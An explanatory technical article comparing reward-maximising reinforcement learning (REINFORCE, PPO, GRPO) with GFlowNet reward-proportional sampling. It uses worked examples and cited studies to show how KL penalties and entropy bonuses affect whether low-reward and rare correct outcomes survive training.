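# Why reward-proportional sampling keeps low-reward modes that reward-maximising training loses

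## Two ways to train on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, a model produces a result, a reward function scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring results more likely. Developers use these methods on robot controllers, on programs that propose new molecules and, late in their training, on large language models. The usual aim is the highest possible average reward. A model trained on this aim for long enough tends to produce a few of the highest-reward results repeatedly, even though other results also received some reward. Researchers call this mode collapse. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a newer family of methods that aim to produce each result with a frequency proportional to its reward. A result with a twentieth of the highest reward then keeps appearing, but only a twentieth as often as the best one.

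### Terms and a running example

The model under training is a *policy*, a probability distribution over what to do or write next. A language model asked for a prime number below ten might put 60% on 7, 25% on 5 and the rest on 2 and 3. A *trajectory* is one complete run of the policy, such as a full written answer or all the steps an agent takes to book a flight. The *outcome* is the trajectory's end result, and the reward depends only on the outcome. Several trajectories can share an outcome, as when one student uses algebra, another uses trial and error, and both get 42. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) define a function that maps each trajectory to exactly one outcome, so they can study how training affects answers regardless of wording.

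A *mode* is an outcome, or a cluster of similar outcomes, with higher reward than the outcomes around it. Among drug candidates, for example, a family of compounds that share one ring skeleton and all bind well to the target protein would be one mode.

Suppose now that a task has just four outcomes, A, B, C and D, with rewards 1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0. C is a *low-reward mode*: it earns little, but more than zero. Reward maximisation looks for the policy p with the highest expected reward,

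J(p) = Σ p(x) R(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and it reaches 1 only when A has all the probability. Each percentage point moved from B to A gains 0.005, and each point moved from C to A gains 0.0095. (If a second outcome also paid 1, any split between the two would be equally good, and the formula gives no reason to keep both.)

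Reward-proportional sampling has the aim

p(x) = R(x)/Z, with Z = Σ R(x).

Z is the *partition function*, the sum of all rewards. Dividing each reward by Z turns it into a probability. Here, Z = 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.55.

| Outcome | Reward | Share at the maximiser's optimum | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 64.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 32.3% |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 3.2% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

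The variety has a price. The proportional sampler's average reward is 0.81, against 1 for the maximiser.

The *advantage* of a trajectory is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. A policy that chooses each of the four outcomes 25% of the time has an average reward of 0.39, so the advantages are +0.61 for A, +0.11 for B, −0.34 for C and −0.39 for D. C's advantage is almost as low as D's, even though C earns some reward and D earns none. The *reference model* is the model before reinforcement learning, for instance a chat model that has learned to follow instructions from written examples. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, so that it does not drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

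That penalty is usually a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree, and its value depends on which of the two does the averaging. With p for the policy and q for the target, the two directions, as Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues (2022), in *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks*, define them for GFlowNets, are:

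- reverse KL = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)], an average over the policy's samples
- forward KL = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)], an average over the target's samples

Suppose the target is the proportional shares, and a policy has lost C and puts two thirds of its probability on A and one third on B. The reverse KL is 0.03, close to a perfect match. The forward KL is infinite, because the target includes C and the policy gives it no probability.

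Reverse KL does penalise a policy that collapses onto one mode. The term for a missing outcome is zero, but its probability moves to other outcomes, and the excess there raises the divergence. A policy with everything on A, for example, has a reverse KL of 0.44. *TMPO* (2026), which applies the distinction to image generators, therefore goes too far in concluding that such a collapse can carry no penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds that the familiar labels, "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mass covering" for forward KL, hold when the model is too simple to fit the target. A flexible model that reaches the minimum of either one can reproduce a target with many modes. But training rarely reaches the exact minimum, and including C accounts for only the last 0.03 of the reduction in reverse KL, so C is easily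 lost.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE is the oldest of three reward-maximising algorithms that recur in this subject. Williams (1992) described it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm samples an output, subtracts a baseline from its reward, and changes each parameter by a learning rate times this difference times the gradient of the output's log-probability. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, the difference is called the advantage, and the update makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward.

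Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), described by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes fuller use of each batch of samples by taking several update steps on it. PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved about 20% in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. This clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch without changing which outcome has the highest reward. A second network, the value network, predicts future reward and supplies the baseline. The designer can also add an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours a spread-out distribution.

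*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network. For each question the policy generates a group of answers (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.8 and −1.0. GRPO adds a KL penalty towards the reference model directly to the loss. A widely used variant, Dr.GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation to avoid a bias in the gradient, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

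None of these algorithms has to be used to maximise reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses PPO to train a sampler towards a target distribution, and cites earlier work that closely links GFlowNets to reinforcement learning with an entropy term. What happens to C depends first on the target, which a KL penalty also changes.

### GFlowNets and the case for keeping C

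GFlowNets came out of drug discovery. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) had in mind a laboratory that tests candidate molecules in large batches but can run only a few rounds. Between rounds, a score that is quick to compute stands in for the laboratory test. A policy that maximised this score would, at its optimum, fill the batch with one molecule. The researchers wanted the batch to cover every high-scoring region, so they aimed to sample each molecule x with probability R(x)/Z.

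A program can assemble the same molecule from its fragments in many orders, each of which is a separate trajectory. A sampler that treats each trajectory as a separate item gives outcome x a share proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. If C had 20 routes and the other outcomes one each, C would weigh as much as A and take 40% of the samples. Large molecules have the most routes, so they would dominate the samples. GFlowNet training conditions, such as the later trajectory balance, correct for the number of routes. A similar problem arises in language models, since many texts can end in the same final answer. *GFlowRL* (2026), which brings GFlowNet training to large language models, describes its aim as sampling *trajectories* in proportion to reward, which gives an answer with a thousand phrasings more probability than an equally good answer with ten.

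On the molecule task, Bengio and colleagues counted a mode as a distinct molecular scaffold, the core of rings and links to which side groups attach. Their GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds with a score above 8, while MARS, which samples by a guided random walk, found fewer than 100. The mean similarity among the 1,000 best molecules, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for PPO. These results measure variety among good candidates, not whether training keeps a low-reward outcome like C. The loss also put less weight on errors in small flows, such as the flow to C, than on errors in large ones. It did so through a small constant, set close to the smallest possible reward, because Bengio and colleagues were most interested in the top modes. Their theory also requires every reward to be positive, since training compares logarithms. A designer with an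 outcome like D can forbid the steps that lead to it or give it a tiny positive reward. With a reward of 0.001, D's share would be 0.06%.

One reason to keep C is that the reward may be wrong. The molecular score stood in for a laboratory test, which itself stood in for a clinical trial. For language models, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward learned from data always has some error. If C deserves 2 and the scorer gave it 0.05, developers can still check C when a sampler produces it 32 times in 1,000 runs, but they get no further evidence about it from a policy that has dropped it.

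The other reason is that a poor outcome may lead to a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues note that diversity during training drives exploration and helps the policy reach better solutions. Bengio and colleagues tested something close to this. In each of several rounds, they sampled 200 molecules, scored them with a docking program, and retrained a faster scoring model on the results. The docking program estimates how well a molecule fits its target protein. The GFlowNet's batches stayed more varied than those of MARS and contained better molecules. This result supports variety in general, but the experiment did not isolate what the low-scoring molecules contributed.

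Even C's small reward may be too high, because the scorer overlooked something harmful, and then the proportional sampler keeps producing a harmful outcome about once in 31 runs. Low-reward outcomes can also outweigh the best one if there are many of them. If the task has 1,000 outcomes like C, Z rises to 51.5, A's share falls to 1.9%, and the C-like outcomes together take 97%. Open-ended writing, which has countless mediocre answers, looks more like this case than the one with four outcomes. The standard remedy is a *reward exponent*, a power to which the designer raises all rewards before sampling in proportion to them. An exponent of 4, which Bengio and colleagues tried on molecules, raises A's share to 94% but leaves each C-like outcome with about 0.0006%, so C stays in the target but would almost never be sampled.

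### Keeping, raising and discovering

Claims that a method "preserves diversity" often conflate three achievements. One is *keeping* an outcome, which means that training leaves its probability about the same. If the policy already reaches C in 3% of its runs, the proportional aim requires almost no change.

*Raising* means making a rare outcome more common. If the policy reaches C once in 10,000 runs, the same aim requires making C 320 times more common. A method can keep a rare outcome without raising it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the reference model, so a correct answer that starts 15 times rarer than another ends 15 times rarer. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in practice, when language models reason, probability concentrates on lines of thought the reference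 model already made likely, leaving less for less common ones.

*Discovering* means reaching an outcome that no run has yet produced. C's proportional share, R(C)/Z, is 3.2% even if no run has reached C, but an update needs a sampled trajectory. *On-policy* training samples its trajectories from the current policy. With groups of 64 samples, C appears in 88% of groups if the policy produces it with probability 3.2%, but in fewer than 1% if the probability is one in 10,000. *Off-policy* training, which GFlowNets allow, can also use trajectories from elsewhere, such as a store of past runs or a more random policy. Proportional shares are then guaranteed only if the sampling policy covers all valid trajectories, a condition given in *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025).

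In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the distance between the sampler and its target by the square root of the training loss times a coverage factor. This factor grows as training less often visits the places where the sampler and the target disagree, and it becomes infinite if training never visits one of them. In the four-outcome example, a GFlowNet trained only on A and B can estimate Z as 1.5 and give A two thirds of the probability and B one third. Its loss is then almost zero on every trajectory in its data, even though it gives C almost no probability.

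## How reward maximisation removes lower-reward outcomes

In the four-outcome example, reward maximisation ends with all the probability on A. The path training takes determines how fast C disappears, whether C can return, and what happens to outcomes with equal rewards. A policy with only four adjustable numbers is enough to work out most of this.

### The push on each outcome

Give each outcome one adjustable number z, its *logit*, and let a softmax function turn the logits into probabilities:

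p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

Raising one logit makes that outcome more likely and all the others less likely, since the probabilities must still sum to 1. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward J. A small increase in z_i changes p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and every other p_k at the rate −p_i p_k. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

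∂J/∂z_i = p_i R_i − p_i Σ p_k R_k = p_i (R_i − J) = p_i a_i,

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i. With very small steps, training becomes a smooth motion called a gradient flow, in which each logit changes at the rate p_i a_i. For any two outcomes i and j, then,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Sinha and colleagues prove this as their central theorem and use it to argue that mode collapse comes from the objective rather than from poor exploration.

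If the policy starts by producing each outcome 25% of the time, the logits initially change at rates of +0.153 for A, +0.028 for B, −0.084 for C and −0.097 for D. C's logit falls because C's reward is below the policy's average. It would rise only under a very bad policy, such as one that produces D 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, where the average reward is 0.016. Even then, C's advantage would turn negative once A and B became likely enough to raise the average above 0.05. From the 25% start, B's advantage is positive at first and turns negative once the average passes 0.5.

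It is tempting to blame the baseline, since subtracting the average is what turns C's positive reward into a negative advantage. But the expected update is the same without it. Suppose the algorithm uses raw rewards. A run that ends in C now raises C's logit slightly, while each run that ends in A or B raises its own outcome's logit and lowers C's. From equal probabilities, the expected contributions to C's logit are +0.009 from runs that end in C, −0.063 from runs that end in A, −0.031 from runs that end in B, and nothing from D. They add up to −0.084, as before. In general, the gradient of log p averages to zero over the policy's own samples:

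Σ p_k ∇log p_k = ∇ Σ p_k = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a constant baseline from all the rewards therefore doesn't change the average update. It does change how noisy the individual updates are, and that noise matters when outcomes have the same reward.

### How fast C disappears

The factor p_i makes the ordinary gradient slow to remove an outcome that is already rare. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, not by how far the logits move, and this cancels the factor. Each logit then changes at the rate a_i, and the average reward drops out of the comparison between two outcomes:

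d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = R_i − R_j.

Biologists call this equation replicator dynamics and use it for types that reproduce at different rates. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models the training of language models the same way. The solution is p_i(t) ∝ p_i(0) exp(R_i t), so the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. The table compares the two flows at t = 10, starting from equal probabilities.

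| Outcome | Reward | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 76% | 99.3% | 64.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 11% | 0.67% | 32.3% |
| C | 0.05 | 6.4% | 0.0074% | 3.2% |
| D | 0 | 6.1% | 0.0045% | 0 |

In both flows, C does barely better than D, which gets no reward. But C's share shrinks much more slowly under the ordinary gradient, eventually as roughly 0.26/t, and takes until about time 3,500 to fall to the 0.0074% it reaches at time 10 under the natural gradient. (Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, not a count of training steps.) Neither flow exactly describes a language model, because a language model's answers all share the same parameters, so an update on one answer also affects others.

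Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log-ratio of two outcomes changes linearly in their reward difference, which implies exponential collapse. This is true of the natural gradient, but their theorem is about the ordinary gradient, under which the push fades as the policy concentrates. They argue that the push on the leading outcome, p_i a_i, keeps growing as p_i grows, even if the outcome's advantage stays constant. But the advantage shrinks, because the average reward rises towards that outcome's own reward. With unequal rewards, the policy is certain to collapse onto A under both flows, but the collapse is exponential only under the natural gradient.

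Practitioners usually track this process with the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that entropy falls when likely actions also tend to have positive advantages. Under the natural gradient, entropy's rate of change is exactly minus the covariance between log p and the advantage. If A starts at 1%, the covariance is negative at first, so entropy rises as probability moves towards a rare outcome. Entropy falls later, when A has become common. Entropy can therefore rise early in training even while C is already disappearing.

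### What small groups of samples add

In practice, an algorithm samples only a small group of runs at a time. Once C's probability has fallen to 0.0074%, only about one in 840 groups of 16 runs would contain it. At its proportional share of 3.2%, C would appear in 41% of groups. Sampling settings can make this worse. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) notes that developers often sample at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. A temperature of 0.6, applied to whole outcomes, would cut C from 3.2% of samples to 0.5%, and its chance of appearing in a group from 41% to 8%.

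C also loses probability in groups that don't contain it. For example, the nearly collapsed policy might sample a group of fifteen As and one B. The group's mean reward is 0.969, so each A has an advantage of +0.031 and the B has −0.469. The sixteen advantages add up to zero, so C's logit doesn't change. A's logit rises by as much as B's falls, but A has almost all the probability, so the sum in the softmax denominator grows and C's share of it shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, C loses 4.5% of its probability in this update.

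C also becomes less likely when the group does contain it. In a group with fifteen As and one C, C's advantage is −0.89. Small groups therefore mainly reduce C's chance of recovering later. If the developers later correct C's reward to 2, a policy that has been sampling in proportion to reward produces C within two or three groups, on average, and can start learning from the change. The collapsed policy needs hundreds of groups before it produces C at all.

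By this stage, with A at 99.3%, about 90% of groups of 16 consist entirely of As and provide no learning signal. Every reward in these groups equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero, as is the standard deviation by which GRPO would divide. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* specifies that GRPO computes advantages only for groups whose rewards differ. The problem starts before the collapse is complete. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how a policy that has narrowed to a few strategies produces groups with weak or redundant learning signals, even when some of the answers are correct. Groups that produce no update don't reduce C's probability further, so C can remain at a tiny share for a long time, though it has no realistic prospect of recovering.

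### When correct answers all pay the same

On mathematics and programming tasks, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a task has no outcome like C, because no answer earns a small but nonzero reward. Training can instead lose a correct answer, or a correct line of reasoning, that the model rarely produces.

The objective does not determine whether that answer survives. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that only produces correct answers has an expected reward of 1. He gives an example with five outputs, of which the first three are correct, and a base model that gives those three probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. A policy that keeps their proportions (20%, 44% and 36%) and a policy that always produces the first output both score 1. The objective is flat between the two policies,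 and the gradient is zero at both. A KL penalty breaks the tie, but under plain reward maximisation the training dynamics determine which policy the model ends up with.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the training dynamics always cause collapse, even when rewards are equal, because a slightly more likely outcome receives a larger update, becomes more likely, and so receives a still larger update. Their equation supports only part of this argument. If all outcomes earn the same reward, the average reward equals that reward whatever the policy does. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the flow leaves every distribution unchanged, however lopsided.

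Things change if there is something worse to move away from. Suppose one correct answer starts at 50%, another at 30%, and wrong answers share the remaining 20%, treated as a single outcome. If q is the share of wrong answers, both correct answers have an advantage of q, and the equation becomes

d/dt log(p_1/p_2) = q (p_1 − p_2).

The more likely of the two correct answers pulls further ahead, at a speed proportional to the fraction of answers that are still wrong. When 1% of answers are wrong, just after time 60, the split between the correct ones is 78% to 21%. When 0.1% are wrong, at about time 570, it is 90% to 9.5%, and the second answer still has 3.5% at time 5,300. Its probability goes to zero in the limit, because exp(−z_2) − exp(−z_1) stays constant along the flow, so the more likely answer's logit, z_1, can grow without bound while z_2 cannot. The claim of inevitable collapse is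 therefore right in this case, but the collapse keeps slowing down and is far slower than exponential.

Under the natural gradient, the same two answers would keep their ratio of 5 to 3 throughout training, because their rewards are equal. The choice of gradient explains why two analyses of GRPO appear to contradict each other. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses ordinary gradients on logits and proves that the expected log-ratio of two correct answers grows in favour of the more likely one. The growth equals the learning rate times the group size times the correct answers' advantage times the gap in probability between the two answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient and derive an expected change of zero. Which analysis is closer to a real language model is an open question, and the answer may vary with the optimiser and with how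 similar the competing answers are.

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes the drift in the analysis by Lochab and colleagues more persistent than the plain flow suggests. If 15 answers in a group of 16 are correct, each correct answer's reward exceeds the mean by 0.06, and the division raises this to 0.26. Correct answers therefore still receive sizeable updates when errors are rare, and the updates stop only in groups with no errors.

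### Chance picks a winner

Individual updates can be nonzero even where the expected change is zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe the resulting motion with the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. In the neutral form of that model, gene variants of equal fitness drift in frequency until one takes over, and each variant's chance of taking over equals its starting frequency. A line of reasoning that accounts for 5% of the correct answers would therefore vanish 19 times out of 20. Larger batches slow the drift. The comparison is limited because GRPO makes no update on a group whose answers are all correct, whereas genetic drift never pauses.

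In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax policy on a short list of outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability during training. When one correct output started with a higher probability, GRPO concentrated the probability on it. When all outputs started equal, the policy still collapsed onto whichever correct output was, by chance, sampled more often in the early groups.

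Without a baseline, the drift continues even after the model reaches perfect accuracy. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a model learns to write out a path between two points of a network from raw rewards of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The researchers prove that once all invalid steps have zero probability, the policy's expected distance from an even spread over the valid steps never falls. This distance is a convex function of the logits, so random changes to the logits that average to zero can raise its expected value but not lower it.

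The experiment used a one-layer transformer and a random network of 100 nodes. Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of nodes. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as variety declined. Subtracting a group's mean reward would have stopped the updates made after training accuracy reached 100%, since every path was already correct, but it would not have prevented the earlier loss of variety, when groups still contained errors.

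Sinha and colleagues report a case in which the number of paths to an outcome determined whether training kept it. On a small grid, two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both end points early on, but by the end of training nearly 100% of its runs went to the one with 35 paths. When they repeated the training with each reward divided by the frequency of its outcome, the policy kept reaching both end points.

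If each of the 42 paths had its own logit and the same starting probability, every path would receive the same expected update, and the split between the end points would stay at 83% to 17%. On the grid, however, paths share cells, so a success on one path to the first end point strengthens moves that many other paths to it also use. The researchers plotted the direction of the trained policy in each cell, and over most of the grid it pointed towards the end point with 35 paths. This fits their explanation that the policy shifted towards what was easy to reach. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from this and how much from sampling noise, and results from a single small grid can't establish how often the same thing happens in language models.

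### Rare reasoning in language models

Several groups have looked for the same losses in real models. *All Roads Lead to Rome*, a study of models that reason about images, found them early in training. It sampled ten responses per example at each step of GRPO training, and the variety of reasoning dropped sharply within the first 20 steps. The model had seen little of the training data by then, so most of the training refined the few strategies that were left.

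Hong and colleagues followed individual solutions. They start from a simple model of an update, in which each correct solution in the sample gains a fixed amount of logit and all other logits stay the same. The probability of a correct solution outside the sample is then divided by 1 + α, where

α = Σ p(s) [exp(R/β) − 1],

the sum runs over the sampled solutions s, and β sets the size of the update. If the sampled correct solutions hold 40% of the probability and R/β is 0.1, a missing solution loses 4% per update. A hundred updates at that rate would leave 1.6% of its original probability. The derivation assumes that raising one solution doesn't raise others like it, which is a strong assumption for a neural network: two proofs that share a first step share much of what the model learns from either.

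For the measurement, they took Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available language model, and drew 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They then ran 300 steps of GRPO on this fixed pool and tracked how the probability of each correct solution changed. The comparison covered three groups:

| Correct solutions tracked | Change in log10 probability | Factor |
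|---|---|---|
| The two most likely for each problem | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| The two least likely for each problem | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Those from problems with at most two correct solutions in the pool | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row is the most worrying, because for those problems the pool held no other correct solution. The direction of the changes agrees with the theory, but the cause is less clear than the researchers suggest. Their formula covers solutions that training never samples, whereas the tracked solutions came from the pool the model trained on. A lone correct answer among 64 should also have a large positive advantage, so its probability would normally be expected to rise. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the parameters that solutions share. The researchers call the effect "extinction", which is too strong for a fall to a third. A solution in this experiment is also one exact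 text, so its probability can drop while the model solves the problem just as often in other words.

On problems where a GRPO-trained version of the same model got none of 16 attempts right, a random answer from the untrained model was correct 2.7% of the time. This is consistent with the trained model having lost an ability, but the comparison is biased against the trained model because it includes only problems that model failed.

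Low-probability words seem to be lost in a similar way. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", with which a model often breaks off one line of reasoning and starts another. (A *token* is a word or part of a word that a language model writes as a single unit.) They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. By step 256 of ordinary GRPO training, the model wrote these words almost only where it was already confident of writing them, so it had largely lost the unlikely uses that might have started a new line of reasoning.

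GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a sensible "wait" in a wrong answer is penalised as much as the actual mistake. Huang and colleagues added a term that protects a token in an answer with a negative advantage if the token's probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch but at least 2% of the most likely token's probability at that point. The 2% threshold excludes tokens so improbable that they count as noise. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose to 60.17%, compared with 57.43% for GRPO under the same on-policy training and 57.51% for the next best method. On an older model with 32 billion parameters, the version with the added term reached 52.54% and GRPO reached 48.56%.

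In two variations on the experiment, the researchers protected the tokens at the points of highest entropy instead of the least likely ones, which didn't improve accuracy, and removed the noise threshold, which made training break down altogether. So the gain came from a particular part of the low-probability range, where useful alternatives are mixed with junk but are on average somewhat more likely than the junk. The scores are each method's best during training, which overstates how well all of them perform, and they measure accuracy rather than the number of different solutions. Still, they are evidence that some of what GRPO removes was worth keeping, even for a developer who only cares about correct answers.

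## What a KL penalty or entropy bonus preserves

Under plain reward maximisation, an optimal policy gives C no probability, and chance and the details of training determine how it chooses between equally good answers. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gives the objective a single best policy. That policy gives some probability, though possibly an extremely small amount, to every outcome the reference model can produce.

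### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write ref(x) for the reference model's probability of outcome x. The penalised objective is

J_β(p) = Σ p(x) R(x) − β Σ p(x) log[p(x)/ref(x)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the second sum is the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

p\*(x) = ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / ζ, with ζ = Σ ref(x) exp(R(x)/β).

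Taking logarithms gives R(x) = β log[p\*(x)/ref(x)] + β log ζ. When this expression replaces R(x) in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

J_β(p) = β log ζ − β Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p\*(x)].

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is the reverse KL divergence between the policy and p\*, which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, so p\* is the only optimum. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means matching the policy to p\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence, and p\* as the posterior.

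For the four-outcome example, take a reference model that gives each outcome 25%. The table shows the optimum at three values of β.

| Outcome | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42.4% | 78.9% | 99.3% | 64.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 25.7% | 14.9% | 0.67% | 32.3% |
| C | 0.05 | 16.4% | 3.3% | 0.0074% | 3.2% |
| D | 0 | 15.6% | 2.8% | 0.0045% | 0 |

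The column for β = 0.1 matches the natural-gradient shares at time 10, because the penalty stops that flow at time 1/β. C ends only 1.65 times as likely as D, although C earns some reward and D earns none. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.3), C has almost exactly its proportional share, but D has nearly as much. With a much weaker one (β = 0.001), C is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as D, but A leaves almost no probability for either. Exponential weighting barely distinguishes a little reward from none at any β that leaves C a noticeable share.

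The penalty keeps C from vanishing entirely. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the objective as an ordinary expected reward in which the reward for each outcome is R(x) + β log[ref(x)/p(x)]. The second term is a bonus that is positive when an outcome is rarer than it was in the reference model, and it grows as the outcome gets rarer. At the optimum for β = 0.1, C's bonus is 0.81, which brings its total to 0.86. A has become more common, so its bonus is negative, −0.14, and its total is also 0.86. B and D have the same total, so no outcome has an advantage and the expected update is zero.

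The protection is weak, however. A policy that only produces A scores 0.8614 on the penalised objective, compared with 0.8621 for the optimum. Training noise can easily hide a difference of 0.0007.

### Reward gaps, equal rewards and the choice of β

The constant ζ drops out when one outcome's probability is divided by another's:

log[p\*(x)/p\*(y)] = log[ref(x)/ref(y)] + [R(x) − R(y)]/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their analysis on this formula. It gives the exact ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes at the optimum without requiring the sum over all outcomes, which nobody could compute for a language model.

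Small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-reward answer ends up e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely. A reward model that scores one essay at 0.8 and another at 0.7 has probably not measured a difference in quality large enough to justify that ratio. The same holds for an entropy bonus, with the weight of the bonus in place of β.

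If two outcomes earn the same reward, the second term is zero, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. The remaining term doesn't contain β, so weakening the penalty to give the model more freedom doesn't make the rarer of two equally rewarded correct answers any more likely relative to the other at the optimum.

When the better outcome is also the rarer one, β decides which of the two ends up more common. They tie at

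β = [R(x) − R(y)] / log[ref(y)/ref(x)].

In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. Another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely, with a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the two modes tie at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the preference did switch from the first mode to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

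This rule preserves low-reward modes poorly. Suppose the reference model produces D 100 times as often as C, as it might if D is a common way of failing and C a rare partial success. C becomes more likely than D only when β is below 0.011. At that value, A is already about 10³⁸ times as likely as C, assuming the reference model produces A and C equally often. So no setting of β makes C more common than D while keeping C common enough to be sampled in practice.

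β is easier to interpret when rewards are right-or-wrong. Dymetman shows that each β then corresponds to a definite share of correct answers at the optimum, which depends on how good the base model (the reference here) already was. A target of 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.455 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore sets different targets for different models. A β of 0.001 is far below both values and corresponds to essentially no errors.

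### Proportional sampling as a special case

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, because for N outcomes, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution equals log N minus the policy's entropy, and log N is a constant. Everything above therefore also applies to entropy bonuses.

Now replace the reward by its logarithm and set the weight of the bonus to 1. The optimum gives each outcome a weight of exp(log R(x)), which is R(x), so

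p\*(x) = R(x)/Z.

This is exactly the aim of a GFlowNet. In the example, taking logs changes the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0.05 to 0, −0.69 and −3.0. D's reward becomes minus infinity, so any policy that can produce D scores minus infinity. The gap between A and C grows from 0.95 to 3.0, and the gap between C and D from 0.05 to infinity. The proportional policy scores log 1.55, or 0.44, and a policy that only produces A scores 0. Losing C alone still lowers the score by only 0.03, the same difference in reverse KL as before.

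When the entropy weight β is not 1, the optimum is proportional to R(x)^(1/β). The reward exponent used in drug discovery is therefore the reciprocal of an entropy weight, so an exponent of 4 corresponds to a weight of 0.25.

The exponential target depends on differences between rewards, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing, while doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Proportional sampling depends on ratios, so it is unaffected by doubling, but adding 1 to every reward would cut A's share to 36% and give D, whose reward rises from 0 to 1, a share of 18%. A designer who wants proportional shares therefore needs a scale on which zero means worthless and 0.05 means a twentieth as valuable as 1. Many learned reward models don't supply such a scale, because they are trained on comparisons between answers and have no natural zero.

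So the two kinds of training differ mainly in how they turn reward into a target. For a reinforcement-learning algorithm with an entropy term, C's target probability is 3.2% if the reward is log R, and 0.0074% if the reward is R and the entropy weight is 0.1.

### When several paths lead to one outcome

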